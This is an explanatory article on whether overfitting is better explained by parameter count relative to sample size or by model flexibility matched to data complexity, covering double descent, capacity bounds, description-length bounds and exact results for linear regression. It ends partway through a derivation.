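# Overfitting: does model flexibility matched to data complexity explain it better than parameter count against sample size?

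## The two accounts of overfitting and what each predicts

Overfitting occurs when a statistical or machine-learning model matches its training examples too closely and therefore predicts new examples badly. Every data set mixes a pattern with noise, such as measurement errors, wrong labels and chance in which cases were sampled. An overfitted model reproduces the noise along with the pattern, so its accuracy on the training data overstates its accuracy on new data. Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which a model is too rigid to follow the pattern.

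Statisticians and machine-learning researchers explain overfitting in two ways. In the first, a model overfits when it has too many parameters for the number of training examples. In the second, it overfits when it is more flexible during training than the data can support. The two explanations lead to the same advice on many ordinary problems, which is part of the reason people confuse them. Their predictions differ for very large models and for some small models with an unusual form.

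### A curve through ten points

Suppose a researcher measures some quantity y at ten values of x. The true relation is a cubic curve, and each measurement carries a random error. The researcher wants a curve that will predict y at new values of x, and tries a polynomial:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d·x^d

The w's are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 of them, so the parameter count p is d + 1. The ten measurements form the training set, so the sample size n is 10. Training minimizes the training error, which is the average squared gap between the curve and the measurements. The researcher cares about the test error, which is the same average over new measurements from the same source.

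A straight line (p = 2) cannot follow the bends of a cubic, so its training and test errors are both high. A cubic (p = 4) can follow them. Adding further terms never raises the training error, because setting their coefficients to zero would recover the previous fit. At degree nine, where p = n = 10, exactly one polynomial passes through all ten points. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation, and the interpolation threshold is the point at which a model first becomes able to do it. The degree-nine curve also fits the measurement errors, and it usually has to swing widely between the points to do so. Its training error is zero, but its test error is very high.

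Above degree nine, infinitely many polynomials pass through the ten points, and the training procedure determines which one is fitted. Often it is the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating curve whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, show polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to data from a cubic. Degrees 3 and 1,000 predict well, while degrees 1 and 20 do not. Anyone who explains overfitting by counting parameters has to explain why a polynomial with 1,001 coefficients predicts well.

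A researcher can also deliberately steer training towards simple curves, which is called regularisation. The most familiar method adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the training error, so a coefficient stays large only if that reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

### Bias, variance and noise

For squared error, the expected test error at an input x splits exactly into three parts:

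E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f\*(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

Here f\* is the true pattern, f̂ is the trained model, and E averages over possible training sets and over the noise in the new label. The squared term measures the bias, which is how far the average prediction lies from the truth. The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. The last term, σ², is the noise in the new label, which no model can predict. In the ten-point example, the straight line has high bias and low variance, because ten fresh measurements would give nearly the same line, wrong in the same places. The degree-nine curve has low bias and high variance.

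Textbooks infer from this formula that as a model becomes more flexible, its bias falls and its variance rises, so their sum forms a U-shaped curve with the best model at the bottom. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks in their 1992 paper, *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*.

The bias-variance formula is an identity that holds for any method, but the trade-off between bias and variance is a generalisation that can fail. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows this with k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to the new input. A smaller k makes the method more flexible. The variance due to label noise is σ²/k, and the bias is the gap between f\* at the new input and the average of f\* over the k neighbours. Curth simulated 100 training examples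 with five inputs and noise of standard deviation 5, and found that both bias and variance at new inputs fell as k rose from 1 to 10, so there was no trade-off in that range. Bias can fall because the nearest example may be some way from the new input, and averaging several examples around it can give a better estimate of the value there. When Curth removed the noise, an intermediate k still predicted new inputs best, so too much flexibility for the sample can reduce accuracy even when there is no noise to fit.

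### Curves against size, data and time

A generalisation curve shows how test error changes as the researcher varies model size, sample size or training time. The older expectation was that test error would fall and then rise in a U shape as model size increased, and fall steadily as sample size increased. It would also follow a U over training time, because a network first learns the pattern and then starts to fit the noise. This expectation led to the habit of stopping training early.

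In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Curth reproduced this in linear regression (a weighted sum of input features) with 100 training examples, where only the first 50 features affected the answer. Test error followed a U-shaped curve while there were fewer than 100 features, then fell again beyond that. Double descent can also appear as sample size or training time increases. If n grows towards a fixed p, the model approaches the threshold and extra data makes predictions worse for a while. A large network's test error can also rise and then fall a second time during long training.

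Double descent doesn't contradict the bias-variance decomposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it largely to the variance term, which can grow very large near the interpolation threshold and shrink again past it, provided that training selects a well-behaved solution among the many that fit the data.

The name "double descent" dates from 2019, when Belkin and colleagues plotted the curve for several kinds of model, but the observation is older. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues. Curth suggests that so few statisticians ran into it because they usually judged a model on fresh labels at the same inputs it had trained on. An interpolating model returns the old label at each of those inputs. The old and fresh labels each carry independent noise of variance σ², so the expected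 squared error is 2σ² for every interpolating model. Because this error doesn't depend on the parameter count p, it cannot descend a second time as p grows.

### Counting parameters

In the older version of the parameter-count account, test error rises as the ratio of parameters to training examples (p/n) grows. Once the model has the terms it needs, each additional parameter is another chance to fit noise, and only more examples can offset this. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) still gives this as the intuition, and a little later shows the U-shaped and double-descent curves side by side.

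Medical statistics has turned the idea into a rule. A researcher who predicts a yes-or-no outcome by logistic regression should have at least ten "events" per variable, where events are the patients in the smaller outcome group. If 50 of 1,000 patients die, the data can support up to five predictors. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, gives overfitting as the reason for the rule. It counts every candidate predictor, including transformed variables and interactions, and for continuous outcomes it mentions a recommendation of 20 participants per predictor. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model*, a 2026 clinical study, still treats ten events per variable as a useful indicator of stability, though not as an absolute threshold.

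The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is thin. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) re-examined three well-known simulation studies and found that they disagreed. One supported ten, another found serious problems between two and four events per variable, and the third found substantial problems above ten. In the paper's own simulations, which covered 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each, the accuracy of the coefficients depended on total sample size and the strength of the true effects as well as on events per variable. A mild penalty, Firth's correction, removed nearly all the bias in the coefficients without changing the number of parameters or patients. The paper measured errors in coefficients, not in predictions for new patients, so its results are stronger evidence against the rule than against the account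 behind it. On prediction, *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* objects that the rule does not guarantee decent performance and does not account for how common the outcome is or how strongly the variables predict it.

AIC and BIC, two standard scores for choosing between models, also count parameters. They reward a close fit and subtract a penalty for each parameter, so when two models have the same number of parameters, the one that fits better wins. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a simulation that compared expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, with a rival theory that had the same number of parameters. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC picked it only 48% of the time, no better than chance, because the rival could often fit the noise and so match the data more closely than the true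 theory did.

Double descent led to a revised version of the account, which still focuses on p but drops the claim that more parameters are always worse. In this version, test error peaks at p = n and then falls. The ten-point example shows why the peak occurs there. At p = n, only one curve fits the data exactly, so training produces that curve however wildly it swings. Beyond p = n, many curves fit, and training can find a smoother one. The revised version is precise because it predicts where the peak should occur, which can be tested.

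Parameter count is sometimes exactly the right measure of complexity. According to *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020), the usual complexity measures all reduce to it for linear models with fewer inputs than examples, as long as the inputs are well-conditioned, meaning that every direction in the data contributes roughly equally. Much of everyday statistics is done under similar conditions.

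### Matching flexibility to the data

According to the flexibility account, test error is lowest when a model's flexibility matches what the data can support. Flexibility here means how readily the model, as trained, fits whatever labels it receives. What the data can support depends on how irregular the true pattern is, how noisy the labels are and how many examples there are.

Nearest neighbours illustrate this because the method has no coefficients to count, and its flexibility is set by k, with smaller values making it more flexible. If f\* is a straight line, averaging over neighbours spread evenly around the new input adds no bias, so a large k is safe. If f\* twists, averaging flattens the twists, and only a small k can follow them. Label noise contributes σ²/k to the prediction's variance, so noisier labels favour a larger k. More examples bring the neighbours closer to the new input,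 which reduces the bias at any given k. Irregular patterns therefore favour more flexible models, while noisy labels and small samples favour less flexible ones.

Wilson gives a version of the same lesson in which the parameter count does not move. He fits three polynomials: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the loss is

data misfit + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

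This loss penalises high powers heavily, so training uses them only when the lower powers cannot fit the data. He tested the three models on problems of varying complexity and training sets of varying size, with 100 repetitions each. The penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as both of the others in every case. It has the same number of coefficients as the unpenalised order-15 polynomial, 16, and was trained on the same data, yet the two behave differently. The penalty assumes that low powers describe the world better than high ones, so it would hurt predictions on a pattern made mostly of high powers. This is consistent with the flexibility account, which says that overfitting depends on how well a model's flexibility matches the complexity of the data.

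A model can also be more flexible than its parameter count suggests. Dubova and colleagues note that a nonlinear model with one adjustable parameter can trace patterns of any complexity, including the outline of an elephant. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) compares a linear and a quadratic model with the same number of parameters. The quadratic model computes far more functions of the input per parameter, and this extra complexity comes from the model's structure, so the parameter count does not capture it.

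Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a model class, which covers every function the model could fit, from the complexity of the one function that training produced. The function can be no more complex than the class allows, but a complex class can always yield a simple function, for example when all the parameters are set to zero. Similarly, the class of degree-1,000 polynomials is very large, but a member that predicts a cubic well is close to a cubic over the range of the data. Much of the disagreement about large models comes from drawing conclusions about the function from the size of the class. Some measures describe the class, while others, such as effective parameters (roughly, how many parameters a fitted model behaves as if it had), describe the function. Effective model complexity, the largest number of examples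 that a given training procedure can fit with about zero error, depends on both the class and the training procedure.

### What "classical" covers

Alternatives to counting parameters are decades old, though writers on double descent often present them as a modern break from "classical" statistics. Effective parameters go back to a 1986 paper by Efron, and Hastie and Tibshirani had included them in a textbook by 1990. Statistical learning theory, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in the late 1960s, uses a model class's capacity instead of its parameter count. Its best-known measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way.

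In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) says a network overfits when it is too complex for the amount of training data. Such a network may make no training errors and still make many on the test set. He calls the relevant notions of capacity "more sophisticated" than the number of free parameters, and says parameter counting is the basis of "the classical paradigm". He was arguing against that paradigm, but today his own theory is often called classical too.

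An experiment from the early 1990s shows how far capacity theorists had moved from counting parameters. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues wrote that the key issue is to match a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data, and that capacity depends on the inputs, the architecture and the learning algorithm together. They trained classifiers on 600 images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 600. A linear classifier with 257 weights misread 12.7% of the test images without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and between 4.3% and 6.3% with it. They then added products of pairs of pixels, which raised the number of weights to 66,049, or 110 for every training image. The error fell to 3.3% without weight decay and to between 0.8% and 1.5% with it. They calculated that the best large classifier had an effective capacity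 of only 196.

The test set was small, and test error partly guided the choice of penalty, so the gap between 0.8% and 1.5% means little. The older version of the parameter-count account cannot explain the drop from 12.7% to 3.3%, which involved no tuned penalty and came with a 257-fold increase in weights.

Parameter counting came to stand for the whole theory partly because it is a fair summary for familiar models. The VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of weights, including the bias, which is one more than its number of inputs. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, notes that for many models the VC dimension is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and that known bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, also grow with that number. A student who works through the usual examples will reasonably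 conclude that capacity just means the number of parameters. Bayesian statisticians were less likely to make this mistake. Wilson quotes MacKay's 1995 remark that it was by then common to fit models with more parameters than data points.

### Where the accounts disagree

Hardly anyone holds the parameter-count account in its strict form. Most people who count parameters treat the number, p, as a proxy for something else. But only the strict form makes predictions, and the table compares them with those of the flexibility account.

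| Question | Parameter count, older version | Parameter count, revised version | Flexibility matched to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does test error peak as the model grows? | No peak; error keeps rising with p/n past the best size | At p = n | Where the trained model bends furthest beyond what the data supports; often near the interpolation threshold, which need not lie at p = n |
| What does more label noise do? | Raises the error; the safe ratio of p to n stays put | Raises the peak and leaves it at p = n | Lowers the best level of flexibility; raises the peak and can move it, because noisy labels are harder to fit |
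| What does stronger regularisation do? | Nothing, unless it removes parameters | Nothing to the location of the peak | Lowers flexibility at the same p; can flatten, shift or remove the peak |
| What does more data do? | Always helps | Helps, except as n climbs towards p from below | Usually helps; can hurt when it brings the training procedure to its interpolation threshold |
| What does longer training do? | Nothing, since p and n are fixed | Nothing | Lets the model bend further; test error can rise, and may later fall |
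| Must two models with equal p and n behave alike? | Yes | Yes | No |

The prediction in the bottom row is the easiest to check, and Wilson's two order-15 polynomials already contradict the strict count's version of it. It is harder to determine how good a stand-in for flexibility p remains, and for which models. The row on the location of the peak is the best test of this, because there the revised version of the count makes a precise claim that could have turned out to be true in every case.

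The flexibility column is vaguer than the others, which is the account's weakness. Saying that a model overfitted because it was too flexible for its data explains nothing if the overfitting is the only evidence that it was too flexible. A measure of flexibility therefore has to be calculated from the training data and training procedure, without test labels, and still rank the models correctly by test error.

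Some measures may fail this test. Allerbo and Schön argue that two recent extensions of effective parameters to new inputs are, implicitly, more or less defined through the generalisation error. If that is right, a plot of test error against either measure will never show double descent, whatever the model does, so the absence of a second descent is not a discovery. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), who proposed one of the two measures, describe it in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* as a good proxy for prediction error at new inputs in smooth problems with few dimensions. This could be read as a success for the measure or as support for Allerbo and Schön's objection.

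Zhang and colleagues, whose work Wilson quotes, suggested a further check, which is to compute a measure for a network trained on real labels and again for the same network trained on random ones. A measure that is equal in both cases cannot explain why the network generalises only in the first. The parameter count fails because p and n are the same in both runs. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity also fail, because they describe the model class, which is the same too. A measure can pass only if it depends on what training did with the labels.

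The data's noise, irregularity and sample size also need to be measured independently of test error. If "what the data can support" means only the level of flexibility at which test error was lowest, the account is circular again, however carefully the model's flexibility was measured. These three properties are easy to measure in simulations, where the experimenter sets them, but not in photographs or text.

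## Capacity theory: what limits a model's ability to fit anything

In capacity theory, the capacity of a class of models depends on how many labellings of the same inputs its members could reproduce, and it is fixed before any training. If the class can reproduce every labelling, a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that the model has learned a pattern, because a model from the class could have fitted random labels just as well. The two standard measures of capacity are VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Parameter count determines neither, though it comes close for many familiar models.

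### The VC dimension

A class of models shatters a set of n points if it can label them in all 2^n possible ways. The VC dimension of the class, h, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other, can shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so h = 3.

Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the guarantee that Vapnik derived from this number. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of n training examples,

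test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n]

The guarantee holds for any source of data, provided that the training and test examples are drawn independently from it, but it is very loose. Guyon and colleagues' small digit classifier had 257 weights, so h = 257. With 10,000 training examples and η = 0.05, the added term is 0.37, so the bound allows the test error to exceed the training error by 37 percentage points even though there are 39 examples for every weight. Once h passes about 0.37n, the added term exceeds 1 and the bound no longer rules out any test error.

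### One parameter, unlimited capacity

For linear classifiers, h equals the number of weights, and it's tempting to assume that this is true in general. Burges describes a counterexample by Levin and Denker, a classifier with a single parameter a:

f(x) = sign(sin(ax))

Its VC dimension is infinite. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so that xᵢ = 10⁻ⁱ, and give them any labels yᵢ. The following choice of a reproduces the labels:

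a = π(1 + Σ (1 − yᵢ)·10ⁱ/2)

The i-th point adds 10ⁱ to the sum if its label is −1 and nothing if its label is +1. For two points with labels (+1, −1), this gives a = π(1 + 100) = 101π. At x = 0.1 the angle ax is 10.1π, which is five full turns plus 0.1π, and its sine is 0.31. At x = 0.01 the angle is 1.01π and its sine is −0.03, so both signs match the labels.

The formula works for any number of points. At the j-th point, the terms from later points become even multiples of π, which don't affect the sine. If the point's own label is −1, its term becomes π and flips the sign. The terms from earlier points, together with the leading 1, add up to less than π/9, which is too little to change the sign. Each label is therefore stored as a separate digit of a/π, which the classifier can recover.

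It cannot do this for every arrangement of points. Burges shows that it cannot assign the labels +, +, −, + to the points x, 2x, 3x and 4x. Ignoring full turns, the first two labels force the angle ax to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third forces it above π/3. The angle at the fourth point then lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative. The VC dimension is still infinite, because the definition requires only one set of each size that the class can shatter. The VC dimension therefore describes the arrangement of inputs most favourable to memorising, which may look nothing like real data.

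The same trick works for numbers as well as labels. Piantadosi published a one-parameter function in 2018 that can pass through any scatter plot, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, built a smooth version:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √a)

Here x = 0, 1, 2, … is the position of a value in the data set, and τ is the number of binary digits stored for each value. Suppose the data are 0.75 and 0.25, which are 0.11 and 0.01 in binary. Joining their digits gives 0.1101, or 0.8125 in decimal. The first two digits give back 0.75. Multiplying by four moves the digits two places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.01, which is 0.25. In Boué's formula, the whole-number part drops out because the sine repeats. He used the formula to draw animals, to play a voice saying "Hello world" and to produce small colour pictures of 3,072 values each. For 1,000 values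 at eight binary digits each, a needs about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué does not expect the function to generalise, since it stores the data without learning anything from them.

A model can also have many parameters and little capacity. A network whose layers only multiply by weight matrices, with no nonlinear step between them, computes a linear function of its inputs however many layers it has. With 1,000 inputs and 100 layers of 1,000 units, it has about 100 million weights but a VC dimension of only 1,000.

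### Where counting parameters is right

The sine classifier needs a parameter with unlimited digits, which no computer can store. Shattering h points takes at least 2^h different classifiers, so the VC dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, 2023) point out that this logarithm is at most the number of bits the parameters take up. With p parameters of b bits each, the VC dimension is at most p × b, so the parameter count does limit capacity at fixed precision. A classifier with one 32-bit parameter can shatter at most 32 points, even if it uses a sine.

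For neural networks the cap depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Gerbelot and colleagues give an upper limit for ReLU networks that grows as the number of weights times the depth times the logarithm of the number of weights. For units that output only 0 or 1, the limit grows as the number of weights times its logarithm, and some networks of three or more layers reach that order. Even a single hidden sine unit gives a network infinite VC dimension, but engineers rarely use sine units. For commonly used architectures, the parameter count is a reasonable guide to worst-case capacity. Baum and Haussler used this kind of result to relate the number of examples a network needs to its number of weights.

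The worst case does exist. Gerbelot and colleagues state the "no free lunch" theorem: for any learning rule, there is some source of data on which a perfect predictor exists, yet the rule's expected error after n examples is at least

1/2 − n/(2N)

where N is the number of possible inputs. With a million possible inputs and 50,000 examples, that is 0.475, barely better than guessing. The pattern in such a source is so irregular that the examples tell the learner nothing about the inputs it hasn't seen. Someone who knows nothing about a data source would be right to want a class of limited capacity. Photographs, speech and medical records are much more regular than this, and the parameter count leaves that regularity out.

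### What an upper bound can establish

A capacity bound limits the gap between training error and test error. When that limit is low, training error is a reliable estimate of test error, but both can still be high. Burges illustrates this with a "notebook classifier", which writes down the labels of the first m examples and gives the same answer for everything afterwards. Its VC dimension is m. With room for 100 labels, it has less capacity than the 257-weight digit classifier, but if half of all cases are positive, it gets half of new cases wrong. The bound still holds because, over a long training set, the notebook classifier also gets nearly half of the training examples wrong.

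A high upper bound on test error does not show whether a model will predict well or badly. The nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 has infinite VC dimension and zero training error on any data without duplicate inputs, yet it can still predict well. Burges concludes that "infinite 'capacity' does not guarantee poor performance."

For the same reason, comparing two bounds can't settle which of two models has the lower test error, since either model's error may be far below its bound. Many arguments for counting parameters start from a theorem that few parameters are enough to prevent a large gap, and conclude that many parameters will cause one. A large network could still overfit because it has many parameters, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

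### Rademacher complexity and the size of the weights

Rademacher complexity uses the training inputs that the researcher actually has. Give each input a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class whose outputs line up best with those labels. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

For classifiers that output +1 or −1, a Rademacher complexity (R) of 1 means that the class can reproduce every labelling of the given inputs. The sine classifier has one parameter, and its R is 1 on the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. In Wilson's version of the bound, the test error exceeds the training error by at most 2R plus a small term that shrinks as 1/√n.

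For linear models the calculation takes a few lines. Let f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input vector has length at most r. Write s for the sum Σσᵢxᵢ. The best w points in the same direction as s and is as long as the limit permits, so the largest value of w·s is B‖s‖. That gives

R = (B/n) · E‖s‖ ≤ (B/n) · √(E‖s‖²) = (B/n) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ Br/√n

The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. The next step follows because the random signs are independent, so the cross terms between different inputs average to zero. The resulting bound depends on B, r and n, but not on p. With B = 10, r = 1 and n = 10,000, R is at most 0.1, whether each input has ten coordinates or ten million.

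The parameter count can still affect the bound through r. If each of the p coordinates is typically about 1 in size, then r is about √p and the bound becomes B√(p/n). Adding input features that carry new information of the same strength therefore raises the bound, unless B shrinks to compensate.

The necessary size of B depends on the data. Suppose the n inputs have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, which is possible once p is at least n. The shortest weight vector that reproduces n random labels is then s, and its length is √n. With B = √n, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, and no better bound is possible for random labels. If the labels follow a pattern that a weight vector of length 10 can reproduce, the same model on the same inputs gets a bound of 10/√n. According to Gerbelot and colleagues, the length of minimum-norm solutions in general depends on the data, and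 the number of examples needed grows with the square of that length. In this example, the length of the weight vector measures data complexity, and the number of weights does not affect the bound.

Bartlett (1998), in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks*, extended the idea to neural networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which squash their input smoothly into a fixed range. Suppose that the sizes of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. With d inputs and n training examples, the misclassification rate is at most a training-error estimate plus a term of order

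A³ · √((log d)/n)

leaving out factors that are logarithmic in A and n. The number of hidden units doesn't appear, so the network can be as wide as anyone likes. The price is a steep dependence on A. Doubling the weights multiplies the term by eight, and it takes 64 times as many examples to bring it back down.

The training-error estimate is stricter than the usual count of mistakes because it also counts examples that the network gets right by only a small margin. Bartlett's earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization*, explains that networks with bounded weights and any number of hidden units can have infinite VC dimension, but can shatter only a limited number of points, called the fat-shattering dimension, if every label must hold by a fixed margin. A learner that looks only at whether each answer is right or wrong can't use this limit, and for such learners there are data sources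 on which the VC bound is nearly the best possible. The paper also argues that the result supports weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

The bound loosens quickly as networks get deeper. The exponent on A is ℓ(ℓ+1)/2 for a network of ℓ layers, which is 3 for two layers and 15 for five. The theorem shows that a network with many parameters need not overfit if its weights are small, but it doesn't give a usable figure for a modern deep network.

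### Charging for the length of the description

The description-length approach gives up on measuring the class as a whole and charges each trained model separately. Before seeing the data, the researcher assigns every possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

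The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For any one model chosen in advance, the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Each model h gets its own limit t, chosen so that this bound equals P(h)·δ. The probability that the gap reaches the limit for at least one model is then at most the sum of these bounds, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the limits hold for all models at once, including whichever one training picks.

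A natural prior gives short descriptions more weight. If a model can be stored in C bits, using a code in which no file is the beginning of another, it can have P(h) = 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) = 0.693·C. Take n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. A network that compresses to 8,000 bits, one kilobyte, has a gap of at most

√[(5,545 + 3) / 100,000] ≈ 0.24

The bound on the gap is about 0.74 at 80,000 bits and reaches 1 at roughly 144,000 bits. If the compressed model makes no training errors, a sharper version of the argument removes the square root and bounds the error by (5,545 + 3)/50,000, about 0.11, for an 8,000-bit model.

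Parameter counting is the crudest version of this calculation. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to store, and the formula then allows a gap of about 15, which is useless. The bound becomes informative only if the trained network can be compressed more than 200 times over, and whether that's possible depends on what it learned. With ten classes, 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a model that reproduces them all can't, except by luck, have a shorter description than that. The bound for such a model is above 1, which is appropriate because no model can predict new random labels. A network trained on real labels may compress much further, so the measure can pass Zhang and colleagues' check.

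PAC-Bayes bounds refine this by bounding the average error of a spread of models Q instead of a single one. The term ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by the divergence between Q and P, which measures how far training moved the spread from the prior. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, the digits that distinguish them don't add to the bound. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound from this family to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for a model with millions of parameters. He adds that some recent bounds get tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks can compress to smaller files. He considers it an open question why they compress better.

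The prior must be fixed without looking at the training labels, but it need not be correct, because a poor choice loosens the bound without making it false. Many of these guarantees apply to a compressed version of the network rather than the one that training produced, which limits their practical use. Wilson replies that the compressed version often performs nearly as well.

### Soft preferences or a smaller class

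Wilson uses these bounds to argue against the usual remedy for overfitting, which is to pick a smaller class of models. He calls this a restriction bias and contrasts it with a soft inductive bias, which prefers some solutions over others but rules none out. His penalised polynomial of order 15, which did as well as or better than the other models at every sample size, has a soft bias. A classifier that uses the sign of that polynomial has a VC dimension of 16 with or without the penalty, so the VC dimension can't reflect the penalty's effect, but the description-length bound can, through the prior.

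He makes the same case for network architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Engineers usually impose this as a hard constraint, by removing weights from a more general network and forcing the rest to repeat across positions. The alternative is to keep all the weights and penalise departures from the convolutional pattern. Finzi, Wilson and colleagues tested a version of this approach for several kinds of symmetry in 2021. The soft preference often did as well as the hard constraint when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was approximate or absent.

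Wilson also blames a bad prior for some of the support for mid-sized models. Bishop's 2006 textbook compares polynomials by how probable each makes the training data, and an intermediate order scores highest. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike, because under such a prior a high-order polynomial rarely produces anything that looks like real data. With a prior that shrinks the higher-order coefficients more, the same comparison could have favoured a polynomial of any order.

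The contrast between preferring and restricting is less sharp than Wilson's terms suggest. As Gerbelot and colleagues note, minimising the training error plus a penalty gives the same solutions as minimising the training error under a cap on complexity, with a different cap for each strength of penalty. A soft preference therefore amounts to a restriction whose size depends on the data. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation already worked this way in the 1970s, by nesting classes of models and choosing among them. Wilson accepts the connection, but says that people rarely used the method as a recipe for models of unlimited size. The practical advice does change, to choosing a large class and putting the effort into the preference.

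### Networks drawn at random

Where a neural network's preference for simple solutions comes from is a separate question. A common answer is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the optimiser from the problem. They considered a ReLU network of width W and depth D, whose weights lie between two fixed limits, and picked its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can describe the true pattern, the chance that the random network is wrong on a new input is at most of the order

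wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. "Wrong" here means off by more than the tolerance.

The argument works by comparing volumes in weight space. Call a weight setting bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction t of new inputs. A bad setting fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn), so on average the bad settings that fit the training data fill less than e^(−tn) of the space. Good settings fill a share V that does not shrink with n. When t is somewhat larger than ln(1/V)/n, e^(−tn) is far smaller than V, and nearly every setting that fits the training data is good. The quantity ln(1/V) plays the same role as the description length in the earlier bound.

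Finally, the paper shows that V isn't too small by "lifting" the small network into the large one. Only the weights that lead into the w useful units of each layer, roughly wW per layer, need particular values. The other weights can take almost any value without changing the output. The extra factor of d arises because small errors in the weights can grow as they pass through the layers.

A network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about ten million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can solve the same problem, the term wdWD is 300,000, whereas the VC dimension of the large class can be of the order of W²D², or 100 million. Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its parameter count but only doubles the number of examples the theorem requires, so an oversized network needs more examples under the theorem, though many fewer than its parameter count implies.

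Nobody can run this learner, because there's no practical way to sample uniformly from the settings that fit. But it shows that these networks can generalise without help from the optimiser. Wilson cites a related experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and got test results competitive with ordinary training. The optimiser can still matter. Gerbelot and colleagues rank the architecture as the larger influence, but describe cases where two optimisers reach the same training error and different test errors.

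Label noise weakens the result considerably. Madhow and Wang let an adversary alter m of the labels and still require the network to fit every label. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, up to the same factors. When a fixed fraction ε of the labels is altered, the paper's best error bound is about Wε, so at a width of 1,000 the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is altered.

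## Linear regression, where the test error can be calculated exactly

Capacity bounds put an upper limit on test error, but that limit is rarely close to the actual value. For linear regression with random inputs, mathematicians can calculate the test error itself for any parameter count p and sample size n, so we can check exactly what the ratio p/n determines and what it does not.

### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

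Suppose each example has p inputs, all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_p·x_p + ε

The noise ε has variance σ², and the squared coefficients add up to r², the size of the signal. A researcher collects n examples and estimates the coefficients by least squares. When p is larger than n, many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly, and the researcher takes the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero.

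The expected squared error on a new example is σ² plus the squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients. This squared distance is the excess test error, which better estimates could reduce. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of r².

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the expected excess error for any finite n and p:

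σ²·p/(n − p − 1), if p ≤ n − 2

r²·(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n − 1), if p ≥ n + 2

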